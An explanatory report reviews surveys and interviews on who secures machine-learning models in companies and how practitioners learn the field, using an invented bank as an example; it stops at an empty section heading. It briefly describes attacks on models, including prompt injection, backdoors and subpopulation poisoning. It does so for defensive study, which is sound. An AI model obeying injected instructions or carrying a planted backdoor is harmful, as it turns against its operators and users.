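# Who Secures Machine-Learning Models Inside Companies, and How Practitioners Learn to Do It

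## What machine-learning security involves and which jobs touch it

Machine-learning (ML) security means protecting a machine-learning model, its training data and its outputs from deliberate attack. A machine-learning model is software whose behaviour comes from patterns in example data, whereas a conventional program follows rules written by a programmer. Companies use these models to filter spam, recognise faces, detect fraud and answer customers' questions. An ML practitioner is anyone whose job includes building, training, deploying or maintaining these models.

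Machine-learning security has two parts. The first is general IT security applied to models, such as controlling who can log in to the training servers, patching software and encrypting stored files. The second deals with adversarial machine learning (AML), meaning attacks that work through a model's inputs, outputs or training data, and the defences against them. An AML attacker may not need to break into anything, because sending the model an odd input or putting up a web page that ends up in somebody's training data can be enough. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They classify attacks that exploit the statistical nature of models and leave attacks on the surrounding platforms to the ordinary cybersecurity literature.

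AML defence is also less settled than IT security. Vassilev and colleagues point out that cryptographers can prove some of their algorithms secure under stated conditions, but no such proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms. Most defences therefore seem to work until someone finds a better attack. Companies have to keep maintaining them, but in many companies nobody clearly has that job.

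An invented bank, used here as an example, has a model that scores loan applicants by how likely they are to repay. The bank trains the model on its own repayment records and on consumer data bought from a broker. Car dealers and online shops that partner with the bank send in applicants' details through an API (application programming interface, a channel through which one program queries another) and get a score back. The model runs on servers rented from a cloud company. It is a predictive model, unlike generative AI, which produces text or images. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that predictive systems still made up most industrial uses of AI.

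### What attackers do and what they gain

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input slightly so that a deployed model gets it wrong. At the bank, the attacker's goal is a loan that an honest application would not be approved for. The change can be simple, as with a commercial detector of phishing pages, described by Vassilev and colleagues, whose real-life attackers cropped, masked or blurred images.

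Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The aim may be simple sabotage or a backdoor, which is a pattern that makes the model misjudge any input containing it. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's spam filter and get their other messages past it.

In an inversion attack, the attacker queries a model to recover information about its training data, such as what a typical defaulter in the bank's records looks like. A related attack, membership inference, determines whether a particular person's record was in the training set. Vassilev and colleagues use "inversion" only for reconstructing a typical member of a class and treat membership inference as a separate attack.

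Model theft, or model extraction, gives the attacker a working copy of a model without the cost of building one. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) to securing the systems that train and run models, describes two methods. An attacker can take the file from a badly protected server, which is an ordinary IT failure, or send an unrestricted API enough queries to rebuild the model from its answers. Attackers often use the copy to prepare another attack. A fraudster, for example, can use it to test evasive applications in private.

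In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its operator. The attacker can gain anything from a false summary to the user's private data or control of an account. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Devil is in the Context* that the same sentence can be an attack or a legitimate instruction, depending on what the user asked for. The bank's scoring model is safe from this because it reads figures, but an assistant that summarised applicants' letters for loan officers would be vulnerable.

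A malicious model file runs the attacker's code on the computer of whoever loads it, which can give the attacker access to much more than the model. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, that a security database had flagged as unsafe. They found that 22.1% were named in the code of at least one open-source project. This does not prove that anyone ran the files, but the researchers found no check of a model's origin in the recurring usage patterns they extracted.

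### Security and privacy

NIST's (2025) draft of its Privacy Framework 1.1, a voluntary guide for organisations, focuses on the problems that people may suffer when an organisation handles data, such as embarrassment, discrimination or lost money. These problems can arise without a security incident, so good cybersecurity helps protect privacy but is not enough. (The draft dates from April 2025, and NIST (2026) promised the final version during 2026.) *NIST Updates Its Privacy Framework to Address AI* (2025), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, includes bias in AI-assisted decisions, which can occur without an attacker, among the privacy risks that the draft covers.

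If the bank turned people down because of shopping habits they never knew it had bought data on, it would have a privacy problem but not a security problem. A competitor who copied the model through the API would create a security problem because the bank would lose a trade secret, though perhaps no customer would lose anything. Privacy and security overlap in inversion and membership inference, which are attacks on the model that harm the people in its training data. Merely confirming that a person's record is there can do harm, for example when the data come from a study of patients with a rare disease.

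AML researchers use "privacy" for the secrecy of the model as well as the protection of people, which can mislead. Vassilev and colleagues list model theft as a privacy attack, for example, but a company's privacy office might not consider it their responsibility. Protecting people's data and preventing model theft also require different defences. Differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from a model's output, protects against membership inference but gives no guarantee against model theft. A bank that adopted it at the insistence of its privacy staff would still need someone to restrict queries to the API.

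### A model's life and the people who handle it

Three technical jobs recur in descriptions of this work. A data engineer gathers, cleans and joins the data. A data scientist chooses the method, trains the model and judges how good it is. An ML engineer turns the result into a running service, watches it and retrains it when necessary. OpenSSF divides a model's life into nine stages and names the jobs at each. Condensed to five and applied to the bank, with privacy staff and suppliers added, the scheme looks like this:

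| Stage | What happens at the bank | Who usually handles it | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Staff join repayment records to the broker's file | Data engineer; privacy or legal staff; the broker | Insert false records or change labels |
| Training | Staff try out methods and fit the model | Data scientist; suppliers of software and ready-made models | Plant a backdoor in a downloaded model or harmful code in a software library |
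| Evaluation | Staff compare scores with past loans whose outcome they know | Data scientist; test engineer | Alter the test data so that a bad model passes |
| Deployment | The model goes behind the API | ML engineer; infrastructure staff; the cloud company | Swap the approved file for another; attempt evasion, inversion or theft through queries |
| Monitoring | Staff watch for falling accuracy and retrain | ML engineer; security team | Set off false alarms until staff ignore them; poison the new data |

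OpenSSF also places a product security engineer, a security specialist who sits with the development team, at all nine of its stages. This is a design for a well-staffed company, not a finding about real companies, where interviewers have found that the teams involved often work in isolation. Privacy has a weaker position even in the design. The guide describes a data governance analyst who checks that data use complies with privacy law and internal policy, and who has little view of the data once they enter training, but its stage-by-stage table omits this analyst.

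Some of the work happens outside the company. The bank did not collect the broker's data, and it shares responsibility for protecting its rented servers with the cloud company. With generative AI, even more of the work happens outside, because different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application, as Vassilev and colleagues observe. A bank that rents a language model for its assistant depends on decisions about training data that another company made, perhaps years earlier, and that the bank's engineers cannot inspect.

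### One attack across several teams

Suppose a fraud ring gets records for a few hundred invented people into the broker's file, all with the same rare pairing of occupation and postal district and a perfect repayment history. The data engineer checks that the file has the right columns, no gaps and no absurd ages, and it passes. The data scientist trains the model and measures its accuracy on records held back for testing. Accuracy is as good as ever because the false records concern a tiny group, and if some of the test records come from the same file, they contain the same falsehood. The ML engineer then deploys exactly the model that passed the tests.

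Weeks later, applications with the rare pairing begin to arrive through a partner's connection. The model scores them highly, and the bank pays out the loans. The security team sees valid logins and normal traffic. Months later, the lending department notices a cluster of bad loans, which looks like the result of bad luck or a poor model.

Researchers call this kind of attack subpopulation poisoning. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the attacker needs very little knowledge of the model, and the number of false records required is proportional to the size of the target group. Poisoning aimed at a few cases is much harder to defend against than poisoning that ruins the model's overall performance, which usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. There is even a theoretical impossibility result for defenses against subpopulation poisoning.

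The available defences apply mostly before or during training. Staff can restrict who may alter the data, record where each item came from, and discard items that look unusual or that lower the model's accuracy when added. They can also train several models on separate portions of the data and let them vote, so that one poisoned portion has less influence on the result. Staff can inspect a finished model for backdoors before release, but researchers designed most of these methods for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns, so they are little help with a credit-scoring model. After deployment, poison forensics can trace an attack back to the records that caused it, but only if somebody has first recognised the bad loans as an attack. The data engineer, who had the best chance of stopping this attack, never sees the loans, and the lending department has no reason to look at the training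 file.

### Responsibility, accountability and governance

"Whose job was it to stop the fraud?" can mean who was responsible for doing the work or who was accountable, meaning who has to answer for whether it was done. At the bank, the data engineer might be responsible for checking the broker's file, while the head of consumer lending, who has never opened the file, is accountable for the check. By convention, several people can be responsible for a task, but only one should be accountable.

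OpenSSF presents its mapping as a way to see who is accountable at each stage, but the mapping lists two to four jobs per stage and omits executives, so it shows only who does the work.

One candidate is the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive who leads a company's security team. The CISO is already responsible for servers and logins. It is less clear that the CISO can also be responsible for the model, because some AML defences affect things outside the security team's control. Adversarial training, which adds evasive inputs and their correct answers to the training data, makes a model harder to fool but usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. For the bank, lower accuracy means refusing more good applicants or granting more bad loans. Vassilev and colleagues leave each organisation to decide whether to prioritise accuracy or resistance to attack, and at the bank that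 decision would affect the lending department at least as much as the security team.

Decisions of that sort belong partly to AI governance, a company's rules and decisions on which AI it uses, for what and under whose authority. Governance is wider than security. It covers whether the bank may refuse a loan on the model's score alone, which the bank would have to decide even if no attackers existed. Stopping someone with a partner's stolen login from pulling a million scores is a security problem. Buying the broker's file involves both, because someone has to decide whether the bank should use such data at all and someone has to find out whether anybody has tampered with it. A governance committee could approve the purchase even though nobody has been told to check the records.

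## Surveys of machine-learning practitioners

Surveys of ML practitioners have seldom asked who secures models, but Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) did in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*. In an online questionnaire that ran from July to October 2020, they asked respondents who took care of model security in their working environment and how they had learned about ML security.

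The researchers first ran a pilot, in which 41 people at AI-related companies and 32 students described in their own words the threats to models they knew of and possible countermeasures. From these answers, the researchers listed 14 defences and four attacks: evasion, poisoning, inversion and impersonation, in which the attacker imitates the records of a person in the data. They then advertised the main survey on their institutes' channels and in machine-learning groups on LinkedIn and Reddit, without offering payment. Of the 1,471 people who clicked on the link, 94 finished the questionnaire, and 83 remained after the researchers excluded students.

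The 83 respondents were not representative of the profession. Sixty-four worked in Europe, 68 had a master's degree or a doctorate, and 49 had only one to three years' experience with ML. Forty-eight said they applied ML in academic research, 39 in industrial research and 38 in industry (they could choose more than one). For some of them, the "working environment" was probably a university laboratory. The remark in the paper's title came from a respondent who said their systems were for research, not production. Boenisch and colleagues also acknowledged that an unpaid survey on security might attract people who already cared about security.

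### Who takes care of security

The question about responsibility offered five answers:

- I take care of the security of my own ML projects.
- I alone take care of all ML security.
- I take care of all ML security together with some others.
- A designated expert takes care of it.
- Nobody takes care of it.

In every company-size group, most respondents said someone was responsible for securing models, but some at both small and large companies chose "nobody". Boenisch and colleagues show the answers only in a chart broken down by company size and give no overall shares, so the survey does not establish how often nobody is responsible for a model's security. Two other tests offer an indirect clue, because they compared respondents who were responsible for security with those who were not, in groups of about 48 and 35. The paper does not say which group was which, so probably either 58% or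 42% of respondents did at least some of the security work themselves.

Three of the five answers mean "I do it myself", but a data scientist who ticked the first might have had a written duty to test models against evasion, or might only have kept the training server's password secret. The answers also don't distinguish responsibility from accountability. If every data scientist in a company handles security for their own projects, there may be no one accountable for the result.

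In their comments, a few respondents wrote that their company's processes ensured security, or that whoever deployed a model also secured it. Several named the IT department, and others named a security team or a data science team. At the bank, neither the IT department nor the ML engineer who deployed the model would likely have noticed the poisoned records.

Boenisch and colleagues found no statistically significant link between company size and the answer chosen (p = .182). A p-value is the probability of a pattern at least as strong as the observed one if there were no link, and researchers usually want it below .05 before claiming a link. This chi-squared test had little chance of detecting a link because it spread about 83 people over nine size bands and five answers. That makes 45 cells with fewer than two people in each on average, whereas a common rule of thumb for such tests is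 an expected count of about five in most cells. Banks and start-ups may well organise the work differently despite this result.

The researchers' test found no significant link between education and responsibility for security (p = .395), although their discussion says that responsible people tended to be better educated. Responsible people also did not have significantly more years of ML experience (p = .212), even though people with more experience tended to know more about attacks and defences. The survey therefore did not detect a tendency for companies to give the job to those best prepared for it. Its question about responsibility, which had five options, also could not show why nobody was responsible for securing some models. Researchers have investigated this through interviews.

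### Privacy law and suppliers

Boenisch and colleagues also asked about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, which had applied for just over two years. For this analysis, they included only the 64 respondents they counted as working in the EU. Most said that the law had not changed their ML security practices at all. People whose data was unrelated to individuals reported significantly less change than the others, but even those who worked directly with personal data did not report great changes.

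Respondents mostly described changes to how data was handled before training: safer storage, anonymisation, less collection and more documentation. One respondent could no longer use many of the features that earlier models had relied on. Respondents were most often unsure about the right to be forgotten, which lets a person ask a company to delete their data. One respondent saw a contradiction between this right and the legal requirement to keep only necessary data, because a company can delete someone's records later only if it keeps a link between the records and the person.

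Several respondents left security to their suppliers. When asked what the GDPR had changed, one answered, "checked some boxes in AWS", Amazon's cloud service. Another trained and stored everything with Google and Amazon and hoped that the default security was enough. None of the five answers to the question about responsibility was a supplier, so people like these had to choose something else. The survey may therefore overstate how much of the work companies did themselves.

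Practitioners also rely on suppliers for the models themselves. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners between 21 April and 6 July 2023 for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). Of these, 48.1% said they took models trained by a third party and trained them further on their own data. Protecting that data would not help them against a backdoor already in the downloaded model.

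### Where practitioners learned

When Boenisch and colleagues asked how people had built up their knowledge of ML security, respondents could tick as many sources as applied.

| Source of knowledge | Respondents (of 83) |
|---|---|
| Practice | 61 |
| Self-study, such as online tutorials and literature | 56 |
| Workshops and tutorials | 30 |
| University courses | 25 |
| Other | 6 |

Fifteen people ticked only self-study, 13 only practice and 14 only those two, so about half the sample had never been formally taught the subject. Another 15 ticked all four main sources. They make up more than half of the people who had learned at university, so university courses mostly reached people who were also learning from the other three sources.

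Only 10–20% of respondents had put a defence in place against any one of the four attacks. (The paper's text refers to implementing an attack, but the questionnaire asked about solutions to prevent one.) Most of the 61 who answered "practice" must therefore have meant something broader, perhaps general security measures or years of building models. The question was also worded as if every respondent had some knowledge to account for. One person commented that they had not yet worked with sensitive data and so had not needed to build up any knowledge.

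The low figure for university may be out of date. Boenisch and colleagues suggested that universities had only recently begun to offer relevant courses and that these had not yet had an effect in workplaces. People who graduated in 2025 may have had more teaching than those surveyed in 2020, but no later survey of similar size seems to have included the same question.

In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) report a more recent but much smaller survey, of 12 professionals in security or ML. They recruited some with posters at a conference for women in cybersecurity in March 2023 and others through a message board for alumni of their university. The answers are therefore probably older than the publication date suggests. Seven of the 12 said they kept up with threats to ML, mainly for professional growth. Asked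 to describe how in one sentence, they most often named the social networks X and LinkedIn. Other answers included blogs, online courses and news sites, and one person read the proceedings of a research conference on secure and trustworthy ML.

Nobody mentioned capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. Kakkad and colleagues had expected that some would, and later tested such contests on students. The silence of seven people is weak evidence, particularly as someone answering in one sentence might leave out a contest they had once entered. Following the news on X also differs from learning a defence, because it may tell an engineer that researchers have found a new attack without teaching them how to test whether their own model is vulnerable to it.

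### How the awareness score works

To compare people, Boenisch and colleagues turned each respondent's answers into one number, the awareness score. They built it in five steps.

1. Respondents considered 18 items, namely the four attacks and 14 defences from the pilot. For each one they said whether they had never heard of it, knew it but had not implemented anything, or had implemented it (for an attack, a solution against it). A short explanation accompanied each name so that nobody would miss a method they knew under another name.
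2. The researchers ran a factor analysis, which looks for a hidden quantity that would explain why some answers go together. If people who know about poisoning also tend to know about watermarking, a general awareness of the field might lie behind both. One factor accounted for 34% of the variance in the answers.
3. They kept the items whose correlation with that factor (the "loading") exceeded .45. This left 13.
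4. They checked whether the 13 items formed a consistent scale. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the items rise and fall together, was .86, a good value by the usual convention.
5. They estimated each person's position on the factor. The estimates ran from −1.55 to 2.21, and the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

The last step amounts to this formula:

awareness score = (estimate + 1.55) / 3.76

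The median score was .389, and the middle half of the sample scored between .173 and .522. The scale runs from the least aware respondent to the most aware, so a score of .389 does not mean knowing 39% of what one should. If the top scorer had not finished the survey, everyone else's score would have been higher. The scores can rank respondents against one another, but they cannot show that practitioners as a whole know little.

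Boenisch and colleagues conclude that awareness was relatively low, and the better evidence for this is the respondents' plain answers. Twenty-four per cent had never heard of any of the four attacks, although more than half knew of each one. The defences fell into three clusters. Respondents knew general measures and standard ML methods best, such as access control, secure servers and tracking where data came from, and up to half had implemented a given method. Fewer had used defences aimed more specifically at models, such as adversarial training or a delay between queries, but a fair number knew of them in theory. Most had not heard of methods that protect privacy or intellectual property, including differential privacy and watermarking.

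Five items dropped out of the score: adversarial training, secure servers, federated learning (training on data that stay on separate devices), input monitoring and output smoothing. An engineer who had spent years hardening image classifiers with adversarial training would get no credit for that, but would get credit for knowing about homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data. The scale also mixes knowledge with opportunity. Someone whose models never leave an internal network may understand evasion very well but have no reason to defend against it.

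All of these findings are self-reported. Respondents did not have to explain or identify an attack, and the list included no invented item that would have revealed false claims of knowledge.

### What went with awareness

Boenisch and colleagues tested six possible influences on the score. They corrected the p-values for the number of tests, because running several tests makes it more likely that some will look significant by chance.

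| Characteristic of the respondent | Relationship with the awareness score | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Years working with ML | Higher with more years (r = .36) | .005 |
| Develops ML applications or tools | Higher among developers | .018 |
| Company size | No significant difference | .109 |
| Works with data about people | No significant difference | .194 |
| Importance given to ML security | No significant correlation (r = .07) | .620 |
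| Level of degree | No significant difference | .827 |

A correlation of .36 is moderate. Its square, about 13%, is roughly the share of the variation in people's awareness rank that is associated with their experience rank. Years of experience included hobby work. People with longer careers have had more time to hear of things and more chances to implement them, and both raise the score, so the result does not show that experience alone makes someone competent at security.

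About half of the sample were "developers", meaning they designed custom ML applications or wrote ML tools from scratch rather than applying existing libraries. Based on the published test statistic, a randomly chosen developer would outscore a randomly chosen non-developer about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

Boenisch and colleagues compared practitioners by level of degree and concluded that academic education seems to have no significant impact on awareness. However, 68 of the 83 held at least a master's, so there was little variation to compare. The comparison also doesn't show whether a course in ML security helps, since even a doctorate in ML may not cover security.

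The researchers found that people who had used more sources of learning tended to score higher. This could mean that combining courses and practice works well, but it could also be that people keen on security seek out more sources and remember more of what they find. The researchers say they could not isolate the effect of any one source because most respondents combined several.

Of the 83 respondents, 54 called the security of their models important or very important, but they knew no more than the rest. The introduction presented the survey as being about security, so some may have given the answer they thought was expected. The company-size result was just short of significance before the correction (p = .054), and a larger sample might have settled the question either way.

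### Who is concerned about attacks

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners, concentrating on whether they thought attacks mattered to their own work rather than whether they knew the attacks existed. The paper does not date the fieldwork, but one respondent mentioned Log4J, software in which a serious flaw became public in December 2021, so at least some of the answers came after that. The researchers recruited largely by sending direct messages in online ML communities. One community was for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of adversarial attacks and defences, and its members presumably knew more than most. Nine people the researchers contacted declined because they did not know enough or thought the topic irrelevant to them, which would also have skewed the sample toward people who knew more.

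The survey opened by asking respondents about the most pressing security challenges, before it named any attack. They mentioned ordinary security problems, such as access control, 35 times and adversarial machine learning (AML) 21 times. The largest group of answers (52) concerned data, and these were often too vague to classify.

Respondents then read short descriptions of five real attacks (poisoning, backdoors, evasion, membership inference and model theft) and rated how relevant each was to their work. Grosse and colleagues hid a sixth, made-up attack among these, in which a pattern in the training data deletes a model before anyone has trained it. Some respondents called it relevant, but respondents overall rated it well below the real attacks.

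Forty of the 139 respondents had taken a lecture or an intense course in adversarial machine learning. They considered all five real attacks more relevant than the other 99 did but did not rate the invented attack significantly higher, so they were not just more worried about everything. They also did not give a significantly higher estimate of the chance that someone would attack their systems in the next 12 months. General knowledge of ML was associated with greater concern only about evasion and membership inference.

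Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether taking a course makes people worry or whether people take one because they already worry. The industry people work in also seems to matter. The 15 respondents from IT security companies were more concerned than the others about backdoors, evasion and membership inference. The 18 from healthcare were not significantly more concerned about membership inference, despite the risk it poses to patients.

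The reasons respondents gave are at least as informative as their ratings. Those who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders could not reach their training data. This is a sensible argument for one respondent's company, which gathered its data in its own clinical studies, but a poor one for the bank, which buys data from a broker. One respondent dismissed model theft as a business problem rather than a technical one, in effect treating it as somebody else's responsibility. Six answers treated evasion as relevant but saw it as ordinary model failure rather than an attack, for example as overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones.

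Actual incidents were rare and hard to interpret. Twenty-four respondents said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems, but only five described anything that looked like adversarial machine learning. Two of the three supposed cases of evasion concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors deliberately. The clearest account of poisoning involved people whom a security team watching for intruders would have had no reason to monitor. Employees of a partner company who labelled training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them.

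Kakkad and colleagues report a result similar to the one for IT security companies. They conclude that experience or education in security went with concern about AML, while a background in ML did not. Their published tables do not support this. When asked how relevant security was to ML, one of the seven people with an education in security answered "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five without. The p-values are also miscalculated. They give the probability of getting exactly the observed table by chance, whereas the test the paper names, Fisher's exact test, adds the probabilities of all tables that are equally likely or less likely. The full calculation gives about .07 for security education, instead of the printed .035, and about .80 for years of experience in security, instead of .017. With only twelve people, the study could have shown only a very strong relationship.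 The 15 employees of security companies are better evidence that a security background makes people take AML seriously, though they are also a small sample.

### From knowledge to defences

In the 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents which of seven AI security measures their organisation had in place, including documentation, guidelines, incident response and security testing. Respondents who had taken a course in adversarial machine learning (AML) reported 3.45 measures on average, compared with 2.72 for the others.

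This difference is less certain than the paper makes it appear. The main text gives a p-value of .0024 and the appendix .05. Recalculating it from the printed test statistic and group sizes gives about .05, so the appendix is probably right. The test was also one of dozens, and the researchers do not mention correcting for multiple comparisons. Even a firm result would leave the effect of a course unclear. Trained employees might persuade a company to adopt more measures, or they might be better at noticing the ones it has. Companies that take security seriously may also be more likely to hire trained people. Counting measures is also a crude method, since a page of documentation counts as much as a programme of security testing.

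There was stronger evidence for three predictors of the number of measures. Organisations had more measures if they had already experienced a circumvention, if the respondent thought an attack likely, or if they had been running models in production for longer. Company size made almost no difference. This null result is better founded than the one on responsibility in Boenisch and colleagues, because the estimated effect was itself close to zero and the responses were not divided among 45 cells. But the largest size category was "more than 500 employees", which grouped firms of 600 with multinationals.

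The 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues came closer to measuring how exposed models actually are. Its main purpose was to compare the capabilities that academic research assumes attackers have with those a real outsider would have. Respondents picked one AI project and said whether third parties could access its training data, internal parameters and outputs. For 71.6%, outsiders could not access the training data, while 39.5% let outsiders query the model. Among the respondents with inaccessible data, 47.1% used nothing from public sources, but many of the rest trained on material that an attacker could have altered at its source.

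The researchers then tested whether seven characteristics, including years of work in AI security, company size and team size, might explain these differences. They compared each with eight features of the project, such as who had access to the model and how many queries an outsider could send. Neither experience in AI security nor experience in security generally was related to any of the eight features. People with more years in AI used less data from public sources, as did those at companies that had run models for longer.

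This does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding that people with AML training report more defences, because the two surveys measured different things. The 2022 survey asked about courses and counted protective measures, while the 2023 survey asked about years of work and recorded access. Grosse and colleagues also used a stricter threshold in 2023. Because they ran 56 tests, they accepted a result only if its p-value was below .0009. The weakest correlation that passed was −.23, so they could have missed a modest influence of security knowledge. The difference in protective measures found in 2022 would not have come near the 2023 threshold.

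Engineers may also lack the authority to restrict access, whatever their expertise. Car dealers can query the bank's model because the bank sells loans through them, and an ML engineer who wanted to limit their queries would probably need the lending department's agreement. Grosse and colleagues similarly name business models and the type of application as possible explanations. They also infer that regulation is necessary, because security does not seem to determine how companies set up their systems. Their data are consistent with that view, but equally consistent with a company giving its security staff a say in such decisions.

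### Surveys since 2023

Researchers still cite older surveys. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) relies on Boenisch and colleagues' 2020 survey to support the claim that practitioners' awareness is generally low. Boenisch and colleagues asked about four attacks, which did not include prompt injection. Grosse and colleagues did not send their 2023 questionnaire to people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT. Neither group's findings necessarily apply to teams that build applications on a rented language model, where the people in charge of security may never have trained a model.

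Newer surveys are either small or focused on people other than machine-learning practitioners. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), for example, draws on 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models. For its 2026 report, the SANS Institute, which trains and certifies security staff, surveyed 536 cybersecurity and IT practitioners and 57 security leaders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges*. The questions were mainly about how security teams use AI in their own work. Half of the leaders believed that their organisation had a formal governance programme, but SANS Institute (2026) reports that practitioners disagreed.

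No survey since 2023 seems to have asked a larger group of ML practitioners who secures the models. According to an undated notice on the page for SANS Institute's *SEC536*, a course on testing AI systems by attacking them, surveys in general cover adoption, incidents and policies but rarely show which AI assets organisations protect or who is responsible for deciding. The notice's author and a colleague, Sounil Yu, have drawn up a short survey of security leaders to find out.

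## Interviews with machine-learning and security teams

Three interview studies published between 2020 and 2023 show how the job of securing models can go unassigned, and why people who build models may never hear about attacks on those models. Interviewers can follow up on vague answers and notice when someone uses a word such as "backdoor" in an unexpected sense. But interviews cannot show how common unassigned security work or unawareness of attacks is across the profession. If four of 15 interviewees leave security to somebody else, that does not mean about a quarter of all practitioners do.

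All three studies date from before most companies used language models. Most of the interviewees built models that predict, classify or recommend, and none of the studies covers prompt injection.

### Developers and security staff at 28 organisations

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020). At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure. In some organisations, these two worked on the same team or were the same person.

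The organisations in the sample should have been better prepared than most. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and the researchers counted 22 in fields where security is especially important, such as cybersecurity, healthcare, government and banking. All the organisations had fairly mature ML work and knew the secure development lifecycle, a way of building ordinary software with security checks at each stage, although the larger ones followed it more formally.

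Everyone interviewed said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but 22 of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, which may count three government bodies that gave no usable answer.) Only five of the 28 reported a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning (AML), and only six, all large or governmental, were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main threats and said that AML "looks futuristic".

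The researchers then went through a list of 11 attacks and asked which one would hurt the organisation most.

| Attack | Organisations that chose it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model theft | 6 |
| Inversion | 4 |
| Backdoors | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Evasion | 2 |
| Five others, including attacks on suppliers | 0 |

These answers total 29, although each organisation could choose only one attack. The paper's breakdown of organisations by type also totals 29, so the researchers may have miscounted the sample.

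Kumar and colleagues suggest that organisations chose poisoning most often because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users sent it abuse, it began posting abuse itself within a day, and Microsoft suspended it. A financial technology company told the researchers it feared a similar attack on its product recommendations. They also conclude that organisations cared most about attacks that could breach privacy, but this does not fit the table well, because organisations chose inversion and membership inference seven times in total, less often than poisoning alone.

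Many of the security analysts assumed that the makers of ML software had already dealt with such attacks. They thought TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras, free libraries for building models, were secure against manipulation because large companies such as Google and Facebook had released them. But a model's weaknesses depend largely on what it learned from its data, which the library's makers never see. The assumption is more sensible for ordinary software, since a popular library gets a lot of testing. Ten organisations bought ML as a ready-made service, and one respondent likewise expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

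The developers' expectations are less clear. One ML engineer accepted that any system could be fooled, but wanted to know how well it would perform under attack and what the worst outcome could be. Finding out would have required testing the model, and a security analyst who believed that the library's makers had done the testing would have had no reason to offer. Analysts would also have struggled to spot an attack in progress, because ML systems did not produce the kind of records they used to monitor other software.

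Kumar and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security person at each organisation but published only one combined answer per organisation, so readers can't tell how often each thought the other was responsible. Microsoft also had a stake in the subject, since it sold one of the services that organisations were relying on.

### Sketches of systems at small companies

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees to study how practitioners pictured their systems and the threats to them. Two multinationals had refused to take part after internal risk assessments. Eight of the 15 interviewees were managers, and nine of the 14 who filled in a background questionnaire had doctorates.

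The researchers date the interviews to April–July 2019 but also say the COVID-19 pandemic forced them to hold them online, so the interviews more likely took place in 2020.

Each participant described a current project and drew its pipeline, the chain of steps from raw data to a running model, on a shared digital whiteboard. The interviewers asked where security problems might arise. They described evasion, poisoning and membership inference only at the end, then asked the participant to add any relevant ones in another colour. This order let them see what people thought of without help. Five of the 15 did not mention AML until the interviewers asked about it. They were familiar with ML, averaging 6.6 correct answers out of eight on a quiz where guessing would have given 2.7.

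When discussing adversarial machine learning, participants often shifted to ordinary security. One, in healthcare, said that evasion would require knowing which keys the company used, apparently meaning cryptographic keys or access tokens. Another thought membership inference was possible only if someone broke in and logged on to the company's computer. A third took "backdoor" to mean malicious code in a software library, and a fourth believed that a poisoning attack would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure.

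In all four cases, the participant described an attack that can work through normal access as a break-in. This affects who is seen as responsible, because companies already employ and fund people to prevent break-ins. A data scientist who thinks that evasion requires a stolen key will reasonably conclude that the IT department should deal with it.

The 15 participants interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues assumed that ordinary threats such as stolen passwords were real, but seven doubted that anyone would want to attack a machine-learning (ML) model or be able to. Four thought others were responsible for ML security. One, who worked on software for human resources, called it a "concern of the other teams". Another, in healthcare, saw the main weakness as a client whose own systems might be compromised.

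Some companies had defences without knowing it. Three participants said that people checked some of the model's work, but not for security reasons. Two others realised that such checks also made attacks harder. If nobody has recorded that a manual check guards against poisoning, a manager who wants to save money can drop it without asking anyone about security.

Training did not seem to guarantee understanding. One participant who reported no education in security or AML correctly explained how someone could steal the company's model by sending it 100,000 images and training a copy on the results. Another had completed lectures on AML but seemed to think, mistakenly, that poisoning applied only to neural networks. Two people are too few to show that courses do not help. Grosse and colleagues found greater concern among people who had taken a course, but that does not show that they understood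 AML better.

The drawings also took a wider view than researchers, who usually study attacks by trying to fool a single model. Eleven participants presented their project as a sequence of steps, six said that it contained several models or pipelines, and five also drew the surrounding product. The wider view is better in one respect, because poisoned data enter a system at one point and do their damage at another. But it could also leave threats too vague to turn into tasks. When the interviewers asked a participant in cybersecurity to specify a threat, the answer began, "It's like everywhere."

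### Twenty-one practitioners recruited through a freelancing site

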